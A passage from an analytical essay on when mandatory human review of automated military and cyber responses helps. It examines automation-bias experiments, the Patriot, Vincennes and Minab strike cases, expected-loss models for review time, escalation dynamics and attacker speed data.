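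The apparent values of q after 7 to 10 seconds, about 82 per cent for the public and 92 per cent for cadets, are almost certainly too high. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, and about 45 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 trials with advice. The analysis includes 1,592, so it seems to count every such trial, including those in which the AI repeated a mistake the participant had already made. Those trials raise the apparent q because nobody switched, even though nobody stopped the error.

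The practice scores allow a rough correction. With no time limit and nothing hidden, the public identified 52 per cent of aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and the cadets 77 per cent. If each group did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, members of the public began with the right answer and kept it against wrong advice about 34 per cent of the time (52 − 18), and cadets about 69 per cent (77 − 8). On this estimate, the cadets' advantage comes more from being better at recognising aircraft than from resisting the machine's wrong advice.

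The figures for algorithm aversion have the same problem. Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct advice in 45.1 per cent of trials and the cadets in 44.4 per cent. If only about half of the trials had correct advice, participants rejected it roughly nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. The figures probably include participants who were already right and had nothing to change.

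The cadets changed their answers more often for an adviser described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) than for one described as still in testing (4.6 per cent), and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The public barely responded to the description of testing. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign that their trust is well calibrated. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, and the cadets' habit is a good one only where such descriptions are accurate.

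Training may explain the difference between the groups, but the experiment can't prove it, because more of the cadets had a scientific or technical education and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. Nobody's life depended on the answers. The comparison also combines the 7-second and 10-second rounds, so it gives a single rough estimate and doesn't show how performance changes with more time.

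Better machines may also lower q. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose that a machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its reviewer stops 80 per cent of the errors, so that 2 in every 100 recommendations are errors that get through. If a better machine is wrong only 2 per cent of the time but its reviewer has stopped paying attention and catches 30 per cent, 1.4 in every 100 get through. The machine has become five times as accurate, but the combination is only slightly safer. (All of these numbers are illustrations.)

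### A Tornado and an airliner

The Patriot is an American air-defence missile system. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Tornado had not responded to an electronic identification signal. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming towards them on their screen.

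ARI writes that the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, and could in effect only watch. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. It also concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held fire, because the jet's flight path was changing. If the inquiry is right, a longer review would probably have saved the aircraft by producing new evidence. The crew had learned in training to engage early and trust the system.

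Ten days after the Tornado was destroyed, another Patriot battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down. Two such errors in so short a war suggest that the problem was not limited to one crew.

The USS Vincennes's misidentification of an Iranian airliner in 1988 is the harder case for anyone who trusts human judgement. The Forge blamed the ship's Aegis combat system, but Kahn and colleagues say Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected what it showed. The US Navy's inquiry supports them at least on the flight path. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards them.

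The captain decided to fire a little under four minutes after learning that the aircraft might be a threat, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. He had much more time than the cadets or the Patriot crew. Another minute might not have helped, because his crew expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit, so more time could have brought more reports of a diving fighter. Someone whose only job was to reread the altitude and say whether it was rising could have found the error in seconds.

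The case shows that a review can replace good machine data with a mistaken human reading, an effect that q does not measure. An automatic ship might or might not have spared the airliner, depending on the firing rules the crew had given it.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The Israeli military has used a program called Lavender to search large databases for suspected combatants in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said that checks on the people Lavender marked took about 20 seconds each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

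Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the early accounts of operators having only seconds were probably wrong. They think the strikes reflected how much confidence commanders required before approving one. Both accounts rest on journalism, with no official inquiry to decide between them.

If the 20-second account is right, the check would have been weak even with unlimited time. Checking the target's sex would stop at most one wrong recommendation in ten if, for example, nine in ten of the people the program wrongly marks are men. If Kahn and colleagues are right, reviewers may have had time to form doubts, but the rules allowed strikes despite them. A longer review would not have raised q much under either account.

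### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media, quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

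Officials have said little on the record. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said AI tools helped his forces sift vast amounts of data in seconds, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). In May he told a House committee that the investigation was still under way. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Callous Disregard' of Hegseth, Top House Dem Does Not 'Trust' Pentagon* (2026) quotes him as calling the case complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. By October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold their report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times.

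A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. This legal judgement does not explain why the American review failed.

The rest comes from press reports, mostly based on unnamed officials. Much of it concerns Palantir's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces the system to a Pentagon project founded in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000.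 A staff of 20 also has far fewer people who might notice something wrong.

Early reports blamed people and old data for the school strike in Iran. In March, two sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had worked from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argued that AI would probably not have made this error, because a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school.

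Albergotti describes the normal procedure for a fixed target like the compound, which was probably on a list that the US military had compiled over decades. Reviewers would have looked at the compound again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they would commonly have asked for software to compare the images in detail. But reviewers who saw only outdated information had little reason to suspect a problem and request the comparison that could have shown them their mistake.

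Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The military later reviewed the building again without updating that database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators regard the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

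Later reports attributed more of the failure to AI. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cited Bloomberg's sources, who said that some Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven had helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. No one from the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm reviewed the site, and the Pentagon had reduced those teams. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

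If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of an alert as a sign that the intelligence was sound. No report shows that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. The West Point experiment could not test for errors of omission, because its adviser always gave advice or was visibly absent.

According to CNN's sources, as relayed by The New Arab, the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to recheck outdated intelligence, but the military ignored them for "expediency". This differs from the earlier account, though both could be true if they concern different programs or staff. The two accounts call for different remedies, because adding alerts would help little if people already ignore the existing ones.

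Unlike the Patriot and Vincennes crews, the planners faced no incoming threat from the building. It was not going to move, so they could still have hit it a day later. According to officials cited by Hindustan Times, the order for an overwhelming air assault shortened the time to finalise targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average.

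Even at that pace, people could review every target if enough of them shared the work. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for 20 reviewers. At Minab, ten more minutes with the same old database would probably not have helped, but a reviewer with internet access might have found the school in that time. Albergotti notes that, according to Reuters, even Iranian business listings included it.

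On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in Washington titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing made no finding about Minab, but the cases so far mostly support the critics' opinion.

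### The likely shape of q(R)

For a reviewer with a single screen, q is probably close to zero for the first few seconds, then rises quickly and levels off. A simple curve with this shape, for R longer than R₀, is

q(R) = q_max × (1 − e^(−(R − R₀)/T))

Here R₀ is the time needed to perceive the situation at all, T measures how slowly the reviewer works through the evidence, and q_max is the share of errors that the evidence could reveal. With extra time, the reviewer catches a share of errors closer to q_max, but q_max itself does not rise.

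A second source of evidence lets the reviewer catch more errors, but this gain starts later because the source takes time to reach. The table uses illustrative numbers. For the screen alone, R₀ = 3 seconds, T = 5 seconds and q_max = 40 per cent, the limit from the earlier example. The second source becomes available after 30 seconds and can reveal up to another 50 per cent of errors, with T = 60 seconds.

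| Review time | Screen only | With a second source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 13% | 13% |
| 10 seconds | 30% | 30% |
| 1 minute | 40% | 60% |
| 5 minutes | 40% | 89% |

Time after the first minute helps a reviewer a great deal if there is a second source to check, but not at all if there is only the screen. This may be why an extra minute looks valuable in the Tornado case, where the flight path would have supplied fresh evidence, and doubtful on the Vincennes. The real figures are unknown, and accuracy need not improve steadily with time. Under enough stress it might even fall for a while, if a crew uses the extra time to talk itself into a false picture.

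Training can help reviewers catch more in any given amount of time, as the cadets' better aircraft recognition suggests. But it can also make them catch less, because the Patriot crews were fully trained and their training had partly taught them to trust the machine.

A second source helps most if the reviewer receives it without having to ask. At Minab the detailed image comparison was available on request, but the old data gave nobody a reason to suspect a problem and request it. The source must also be independent, because two databases copied from the same old file will agree and make a wrong answer look more certain.

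How much a reviewer catches also depends on the display. The Patriot crew saw one symbol, for an incoming missile. A screen that also listed "friendly aircraft returning to base", with the evidence for and against, would have given them something to check. Kahn and colleagues cite research that the most effective designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. After the strike on Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. Zee News reports that a person familiar with the function told Bloomberg it had already found some anomalies, but there are no published figures on how many it misses.

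A reviewer must also be free to refuse, because q counts only the errors that the reviewer stops. If reviewers recognise 80 per cent of wrong recommendations but feel able to block only half of those, q is 40 per cent, no better than for the reviewer in the table who has only a screen. Albergotti describes the worry that reviewers will give in to pressure to approve targets before they have had time to check them for danger to civilians. A longer mandatory pause eases that pressure only if reviewers aren't punished for refusing.

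## When does a mandatory review step make a crisis safer?

A review step makes a mistaken response less likely and a late response more likely. To weigh one against the other, multiply each chance by the harm it would do and add the results:

expected loss = f(1 − q(R))C + t·l(R)·K

In the first term, f is the chance that a false signal triggers the automated response system during a crisis. The reviewer lets a share 1 − q(R) of these mistakes through, and C is the loss from acting on one. In the second term, t is the chance of a real attack (in the loop formula, t meant elapsed time). The review makes the response too late with probability l(R), and K is the added loss from being late. The formula leaves out the damage that a real attack does even when the response is on time.

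The decision time D varies from one attack to another, so l(R) is the chance that the margin M is negative. If everyone knew D in advance, l(R) would be zero for any review shorter than D and one for any longer review.

Paté‐Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, weighed the same two errors for US nuclear forces. They compared four policies, from launch on warning to launch on impact, which amounts to a very long review that ends when the warheads land. For each policy, they proposed a way to compute the chance of an accidental strike and the chance that the United States could not respond because its warning and command network had failed or an attack had destroyed part of its forces.

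### Ten seconds, one minute or five

Suppose f = 0.05, C = 100, t = 0.1 and K = 60. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the values of q and l in the table.

| Review time | q(R) | l(R) | Loss from mistakes | Loss from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 10 seconds | 0.5 | 0.02 | 2.50 | 0.12 | 2.62 |
| 1 minute | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 2.80 |
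| 5 minutes | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 5.40 | 5.65 |

A ten-second review cuts the expected loss almost in half. A five-minute review stops 19 mistakes in 20 but is worse than no review, because nine out of ten responses to a real attack come too late.

These values of q are high for a reviewer who has only one screen. With the screen-only figures from the earlier table (30 per cent after ten seconds and 40 per cent from one minute on), the losses are 3.62, 4.80 and 8.40, and the one-minute review is barely better than no review.

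Reviewers can also refuse a correct response. If they refuse one in 20 otherwise timely responses to real attacks, the loss for the ten-second review in the table rises from 2.62 to 2.91.

### When the answer changes

A review of length R is better than no review if

f·q(R)·C > t·l(R)·K

The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the rest of the example alone.

| | No review | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
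|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5.00 | 2.62 | 2.80 | 5.65 |
| Attack unlikely (t = 0.01) | 5.00 | 2.51 | 1.18 | 0.79 |
| Attack as likely as not (t = 0.5) | 5.00 | 3.10 | 10.00 | 27.25 |
| Mistakes cheap (C = 4) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.84 | 5.41 |
| Mistakes very costly (C = 1,000) | 50.00 | 25.12 | 11.80 | 7.90 |

Five minutes goes from the worst choice to the best if an attack is a tenth as likely or a mistake is ten times as harmful. The choice between ten seconds and one minute is sensitive to much smaller changes. One minute becomes better if t falls below about 9 per cent or C rises above 112, and nobody can estimate either number that precisely in a real crisis.

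A crisis makes an attack more likely, which is a reason to shorten reviews, but it probably makes false triggers more likely too, since forces are on alert and officers require less evidence. If a crisis doubles both f and t, every loss in the table doubles and the best review time stays the same.

A crisis can also lower q. Ford, drawing on Blair's work, describes how warning officers start with an expectation and revise it as reports come in. If the deadline allows only a few revisions, the outcome depends largely on the initial expectation. An officer who already expects an attack therefore needs more time to recognise a false alarm, and a short review may do little more than confirm that expectation.

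K and t appear only as a product, so cutting K from 60 to 6 has the same effect as cutting t from 0.1 to 0.01. Ford's main proposal amounts to cutting K. The United States and Russia would keep the ability to launch on warning, but missile defences and command networks that could survive an attack would give them less reason to use it. In 2010, he thought smaller arsenals had made this feasible, perhaps for the first time in decades.

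### Before each shot or during the shooting

In an action–reaction loop, where the review happens matters as well as how long it takes. The earlier clash, with ten-second exchanges and g = 1.1, becomes 17 times as intense in five minutes.

If one side has a reviewer in the loop who needs 50 seconds, each exchange takes 60 seconds instead of ten. Even if the reviewer approves everything, only five exchanges fit in five minutes, and the clash grows to 1.6 times its starting intensity.

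If the same person is a monitor on the loop, the exchanges continue during the review. Five occur in the first 50 seconds, so the clash is 1.6 times as intense as at the start when the monitor reaches a first decision. If the monitor hesitates for two minutes, it is 3.1 times as intense, whereas nothing would have followed the first shot during the same delay by a reviewer in the loop.

The reviewer also gets another chance to notice a mistake at each exchange. If each review independently had a 50 per cent chance of exposing the error that started the clash, only about 3 per cent of errors would remain undetected after five reviews. In practice the reviews are not independent, because someone who looks at the same screen five times will probably make the same mistake each time unless new evidence has arrived in between.

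But the loop formula assumes that the opponent is only reacting. A ship under deliberate attack by 30 missiles, one every ten seconds, could respond to only five with a reviewer in the loop. A monitor on the loop is the better choice in that case, provided someone has already checked that almost anything flying toward the ship at missile speed in that area must be a missile.

### If only one side reviews

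If both sides in the clash have a reviewer who takes 50 seconds, a full exchange takes 110 seconds, and after five minutes the clash is 1.3 times as intense as when it began. Adding the first reviewer reduced the number of exchanges in five minutes from 30 to five, and adding the second reduces it to just under three. A reviewer on one side is enough to slow the loop, because the other side's system has to wait for something to react to. RAND expected that the mix of people and machines on each side could affect escalation, and this is one way it could.

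In a race to strike first, a side that pauses for review bears the risk of delay alone, because its opponent doesn't wait. But both sides benefit if the review prevents a mistaken war.

Suppose the 100 units of harm from a mistake fall equally on the two sides. A one-minute review then saves each side 2 units on average, but the reviewing side loses 1.8 units to delay. It gains only 0.2 overall, while its opponent gains 2 without waiting. If the delay did slightly more harm, the reviewing side would be better off without the review, although the two sides together would still benefit from it.

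A crisis is still dangerous when only one side shows restraint. In *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), Schelling warns that a false alarm is more likely to cause a war if even one side has organised its forces for speed.

### What can be undone

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends that safeguards preserve verification and restraint before irreversible actions. This suggests sorting responses by how easy they are to undo, since that largely determines C.

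| Response | Cost if the alarm was false | Cost if the response is late | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a missile | A wasted interceptor, or a destroyed airliner | The missile hits | Beforehand, when setting the firing rules |
| Isolating a network | Lost service until someone reconnects it | The intruder spreads | Afterwards |
| Striking a launcher | Deaths on the opponent's territory | The launcher fires or drives off | Before the strike |
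| Nuclear retaliation | Nuclear war | Loss of vulnerable missiles | Before launch |

If someone can undo a response quickly, the review can come after it. Suppose isolating a network causes a loss of 0.5 units a minute, and a reviewer needs five minutes to recognise a false alarm and reconnect the network. Each false trigger then causes a loss of 2.5 units, so the expected loss at f = 0.05 is about 0.13 units. In the original example, the delay from waiting five minutes for approval before isolating the network would alone cause a loss of 5.4 units.

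Even isolating a network can have effects that reconnecting it won't reverse. If the network carries data from warning sensors, the sudden loss of data could look like an attack on those sensors, as it would have looked to NORAD in a nuclear crisis.

A strike on a mobile launcher is the hardest of the four cases to classify. It kills people and may start a war, but the chance to strike can disappear within minutes. The original example, in which mistakes and delay are both very harmful, fits this case best. In that example, the best review lasts between a few seconds and about a minute, which leaves little time to check whether the target is a launcher.

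Governments have tried to make nuclear strikes easier to call off. Bombers can take off on warning and return if the warning was false, but Schelling pointed out that they return with little fuel and tired crews, so they are less ready for a second alarm than before they left. Leaders may then feel pressure to send them on to their targets because recalling them would leave the country exposed.

Others have proposed radio-controlled self-destruct devices for missiles. Ford reports that Soviet submarine missiles carried such devices during the Cold War, in case a missile strayed off course early in its flight. But an opponent might learn to trigger the devices, or might see the launch and fire back before the missiles destroyed themselves. Relying on an abort order also changes the effect of delay, because missiles that would have stayed in their silos while a president hesitated will instead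 hit their targets.

### Automatic defence with reviewed retaliation

A single alarm may call for two responses: shooting down the incoming missile and retaliating against whoever fired it. The table uses the original example's values of f, t, q and l for both. A mistaken interception causes a loss of 4 units, and a late one causes a loss of 60. A mistaken retaliation causes a loss of 1,000 units, but a late one causes a loss of only 5, because most of the state's forces would survive.

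| Review time | Interception | Retaliation | Both under one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 50.00 | 50.20 |
| 10 seconds | 0.22 | 25.01 | 25.23 |
| 1 minute | 1.84 | 10.15 | 11.99 |
| 5 minutes | 5.41 | 2.95 | 8.36 |

The best single rule is a five-minute review for everything, which gives a loss of 8.36. Automatic interception with a five-minute review of retaliation reduces the loss to 3.15. Any single rule either delays interception too much or leaves too little time to review retaliation.

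The interceptor may also reduce the pressure to retaliate. Ford argues that a country with missile defences has much less reason to launch on warning of a small attack, since it can try to shoot the missiles down and find out afterwards who fired them. He cites the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, which led President Yeltsin to open his nuclear briefcase. Missile defences reduce the pressure only if the attack looks small enough for them to handle.

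An opponent is also less likely to misread defensive missiles. Schelling noted that they are always ready and fire only at hostile objects overhead. Moving a population into shelters, by contrast, could look like preparation for war.

The advantage of having two rules depends on both sets of losses. If airliners fly nearby, a mistaken interception could mean a loss of 400 units instead of 4. The best choice for the interceptor is then a one-minute review, with an expected loss of 5.80, compared with 20 for firing automatically. Neither the Tornado nor the Iranian airliner was a threat, so shooting them down was not a defensive act.

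If retaliation depends on forces that would not survive an attack, its K might be 600 instead of 5. The best review time for retaliation then drops to ten seconds, with a loss of 26.2 units. Using separate rules for interception and retaliation reduces the loss by only 0.02 units compared with a ten-second review for both. So automatic defence with slow retaliation makes most sense for a state whose retaliatory forces are already secure.

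### Does a review only postpone escalation?

In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton argue that human involvement may only delay escalation unless there is a way to halt it on all sides. They add that people might make escalation worse by introducing more complexity and uncertainty.

If the reviewer stops nothing and nothing else changes during the pause, a review merely postpones escalation. The clash that becomes 17 times as intense in five minutes takes 30 minutes instead. In a scenario that Brown and colleagues describe, an AI system warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land that links Poland and Lithuania, and proposes several responses. The commanders have only minutes, cannot verify the warning and follow the system's advice. Their review adds delay but no judgement, so q is close to zero.

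Twenty-five extra minutes can still help if people use them to find out what is happening. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials used a direct link to Moscow to explain that the sudden US alert had nothing to do with Russia, according to Ford. A ten-second exchange leaves no time for such a message. The pause is also more useful if it stops only the weapons. Brown and colleagues would keep surveillance running during any automatic halt so that commanders could follow the situation.

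Brown and colleagues cite the Flash Crash as evidence that people can make escalation worse, because human investors added to the fall by selling. But those investors were trying to protect their own money and none of them was reviewing the algorithms' orders, so they were more like a third party joining a conflict than a reviewer.

Slowing the cycle from ten seconds to 60 allows one exchange in the time that six took before. Under the loop formula, six exchanges at g = 1.1 multiply the intensity by 1.77. A reviewer who approves harsher responses therefore makes the clash grow faster only if each reviewed exchange raises the intensity by more than 77 per cent, instead of the original 10. Angry leaders might approve responses that harsh, especially if the pause gives them time to learn that their own soldiers have died.

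Review can do harm much more easily if the clash would have died out by itself. With g = 0.9, review prolongs the fighting by slowing the exchanges, even if the reviewer changes nothing. If the reviewer's choices push g above 1, the clash starts to grow instead of fading.

Brown and colleagues' demand that all sides halt matters most when the opponent intends to attack. If each side is only reacting to the other, one side can end the loop by holding its own fire.

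### Does a known delay invite an attack?

The analysis so far has treated t as fixed, but an opponent who knows about the review might be more willing to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments, which Payne cites, suggest that adding human control could make a nuclear threat less credible, though the members of Parliament who took part gave the idea little support.

A small loss of deterrence could cancel the benefit of a review, because an extra attack does harm even when the response to it is on time. The formula leaves this harm out. If each extra attack does 200 units of harm, a rise in t from 10 to about 11.2 per cent would offset the 2.38 units that the ten-second review saves in the original example.

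A review delay encourages an attack only if the attacker can destroy the forces that would retaliate, or the people who would order the retaliation, before the review ends. Five minutes of review gives an attacker almost no advantage against submarines that can wait for months before retaliating.

A quick response may also deter less than it seems to. Ford quotes the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who suspected that plans for very fast reactions were often a façade, with buttons that "are not really connected". An opponent might not believe that any president would start a nuclear war on a warning that could be wrong. If so, adding a review step would reduce deterrence only slightly.

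The objection is stronger against de-alerting, which physically slows a launch. Ford explains that de-alerting gives leaders more time after a warning of attack, but may give them less time earlier in the crisis, before they feel they have to prepare their weapons. If one side starts putting warheads back on its missiles, the other has to hurry to do the same, and whoever finishes first has a reason to strike. Critics compare this to 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on acting before Russia could finish mobilising.

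Kristensen and McKinzie (2012), in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, call this re-alerting race a "straw man". American and Russian plans already involve dispersing forces and loading more warheads in a crisis, so any danger from a race to prepare exists today. They also point out that both countries have taken many weapons off alert since the Cold War without causing instability. Ford had already questioned that precedent, because the weapons taken off alert in 1991 were mostly unwanted and other missiles stayed ready. He is right that this precedent is weak evidence about what would happen if every weapon came off alert.

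A review step avoids most of this problem. It leaves the missiles ready, so an opponent sees no preparations to race against. If the rules set no minimum time, a leader who receives overwhelming evidence can also finish the review early.

Kristensen and McKinzie accept that delay can be dangerous for some forces. A first strike against forces off alert could leave a huge imbalance if a single attacking warhead can destroy a missile or submarine that carries many, such as a submarine in port. They found no plausible scenario in which stable deterrence required forces on alert, but this conclusion depends on enough submarines being at sea and secure.

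It also depends on someone being able to give those submarines orders. Ford cites Blair's estimate that, after a Soviet attack in the early 1970s, at least twice as many American weapons would have survived as the United States could still have controlled. If an attack can kill the reviewer or cut the reviewer's communications, a known delay gives an adversary a reason to attack, even when the weapons would survive.

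## How does an adversary's automation reduce the time left for review?

An adversary can defeat a review without harming the reviewer or cutting communications. It can attack faster, send more cases than the reviewers can handle, or plan around a delay it knows about. Automation helps with all three, though it speeds up some attacks far more than others.

### A faster attack

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack leaves a warning window of 20 minutes, sensing takes 3 minutes and carrying out the response takes 5. Decision time is then 12 minutes, and a 6-minute review leaves a margin of 6 minutes. If the attacker's software cuts the window to 12 minutes, decision time falls to 4 minutes and the margin to −2, so the review no longer fits. Decision time shrinks by two-thirds when the window shrinks by only 40 per cent, because sensing and carrying out the response still take 8 minutes.

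An attacker can also shorten W by hiding for longer. If an intruder needs an hour to do harm and leaves no trace for the first 50 minutes, the defender's window is only ten minutes. Speed and stealth sometimes conflict, because a program that probes thousands of computers a second is easier to notice than a person working slowly.

### Twelve cases a minute

Three reviewers who each spend 60 seconds on a case can clear three cases a minute. If 12 arrive every minute, the reviewers can cut each review to 15 seconds, or keep to 60 seconds and let the backlog grow by nine cases a minute. After ten minutes, that backlog will reach 90 cases, and a new case will wait half an hour for review.

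When overload cuts the review to 15 seconds, the loss is greatest for reviewers with a second source of evidence. On the illustrative curves for how much a reviewer catches, these reviewers stop about 60 per cent of wrong recommendations in a minute but only 36 per cent in 15 seconds, because the second source has not arrived yet. Reviewers with only a screen go from 40 per cent to 36.

The reviewers could instead give a full minute to three cases in every 12 and let the rest through. If software picks the three at random, the reviewers stop only 15 per cent of errors. This option beats the 15-second review only if the software sends at least 61 per cent of the errors to a person, and an attacker has a strong incentive to make dangerous cases look routine.

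Delays start before the reviewers reach full capacity because cases arrive in bunches. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and review times that vary around an average of 60 seconds, cases arriving at an average rate of two a minute wait an average of 27 seconds before review begins. At 2.7 a minute, still below capacity, the average wait is about 2.7 minutes. A state that tests its review step on quiet days could badly underestimate R.

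*A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (Booker and Musman, 2020) describes this problem in network defense, where analysts have too many noisy alerts to process and their hurried responses can do more harm than the attack. AI seems to be adding to their workload. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, reported in August that leads triggered by AI agents had grown 2.5 times as fast as leads triggered by people. It gave no totals, so the growth could be from a small base.

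### An opponent who knows the delay

If an opponent learns that a review takes about a minute, it can choose attacks that finish sooner. It can also attack when the reviewers are busiest, or use decoys to make them busy. A decoy only has to take less effort to send than the defender needs to dismiss it, and automation lets the opponent send many with little effort.

An opponent can plan most easily around a fixed review delay. The delay is harder to predict when reviewers may finish early on strong evidence, or when the opponent doesn't know how many reviewers there are or what hours they work.

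Removing the reviewer doesn't solve the decoy problem, though. If an automated response system fires on anything that looks like an attack, an opponent who can imitate an attack can choose when the system fires, and perhaps at whom. A third party could use this to start a fight between two other states.

### The ten-second review survives

The earlier expected-loss example had a 5 per cent chance of a false trigger and a 10 per cent chance of a real attack. Suppose a faster opponent makes late responses more likely and everything else stays the same.

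| Review time | Chance of being late, before | Chance of being late, now | Total loss, before | Total loss, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 seconds | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2.62 | 3.70 |
| 1 minute | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.80 | 5.80 |
| 5 minutes | 0.9 | 1.0 | 5.65 | 6.25 |

The one-minute review, which was nearly the best choice, is now worse than no review. The ten-second review still helps, but it saves only 1.30 units, down from 2.38. The five-minute review is now worse than switching the whole system off. Both options lose 6.00 units to unanswered attacks, but the system with the five-minute review also makes a few mistakes.

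In this example, a ten-second review remains worthwhile until about 42 per cent of responses come too late, and a one-minute review until 67 per cent. The longer review has the higher limit because it catches more mistakes. It stops being worthwhile first here only because faster attacks make it late much more often than the shorter one.

The ten-second result depends on a good reviewer. If the reviewer stops 30 per cent of mistakes, the screen-only figure, the loss is 4.70. If the reviewer also refuses one in 20 timely responses to real attacks, the loss is 4.94, almost the same as with no review.

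Decoys have the opposite effect. If they double the chance of a false trigger, and reviewers recognise them as well as other false alarms, the losses become 10.00 with no review, 6.20 with ten seconds of review and 6.80 with a minute. A state that drops its review because decoys overload it may therefore be doing what the opponent hoped.

### How fast do attackers exploit a new flaw?

The best measurements of attack speed come from cyber conflict. The most quoted are from the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known use in an attack. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief uses the Clock's figures to argue that a human review step can be a "structural disadvantage". According to the piece, the average time fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and the Clock's forecast puts it below a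 minute by 2028.

The data behind the Clock are public. Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* names three sources. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the company VulnCheck each keep a list of flaws that attackers have used, and VulnCheck's database of exploit code supplies some of the earlier dates. Disclosure dates come from the US National Vulnerability Database. The guide gives these results, among others, with the most extreme values trimmed from the mean.

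| Year in the flaw's catalogue number | Flaws | Median days | Mean days | Attacked by the day of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 19% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 | 31% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 21 | 54% |
| 2026 (part of year) | 44 | 0 | 2.4 | 68% |

Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, suspects that the chart mostly shows a skew in the data. Jericho works on a commercial database that competes with the Clock's sources, but the criticisms are specific. The site gives two definitions of its measure, the time to an attack and the time to a working exploit. Its disclosure dates can be later than the real ones, which makes ordinary flaws look like zero-days (flaws that attackers use before anyone discloses them). The Clock lists 320 zero-days for 2024, while Jericho's database lists 89.

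The Clock's figures are weakest for the early years, because it uses the date CISA listed a flaw as a sign of when attacks began, and CISA's list started only in November 2021. A flaw disclosed in July 2018 and listed on the first day would show a gap of more than 1,200 days between disclosure and attack, even if attackers had used it within a week. The exploit-code database was meant to correct this problem, but it probably does so only in part.

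The most recent years have the opposite bias, because nobody can yet count the slow cases. StackHawk (2026), a security vendor, reported in August that the Clock's mean for 2026 had fallen to minus 23 hours. Missing cases can make a mean negative, although StackHawk, which acknowledged the bias, argued that they could not. For example, if attackers use one flaw 10 days before disclosure and another 30 days after it, the mean is plus 10 days, but until the second attack happens, the mean is minus 10 days.

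The forecast is even weaker. According to Zero Day Clock, it comes from fitting an exponential decay curve, which can never go below zero. The curve therefore cannot fit a mean of minus 23 hours or predict when the mean will reach one minute.

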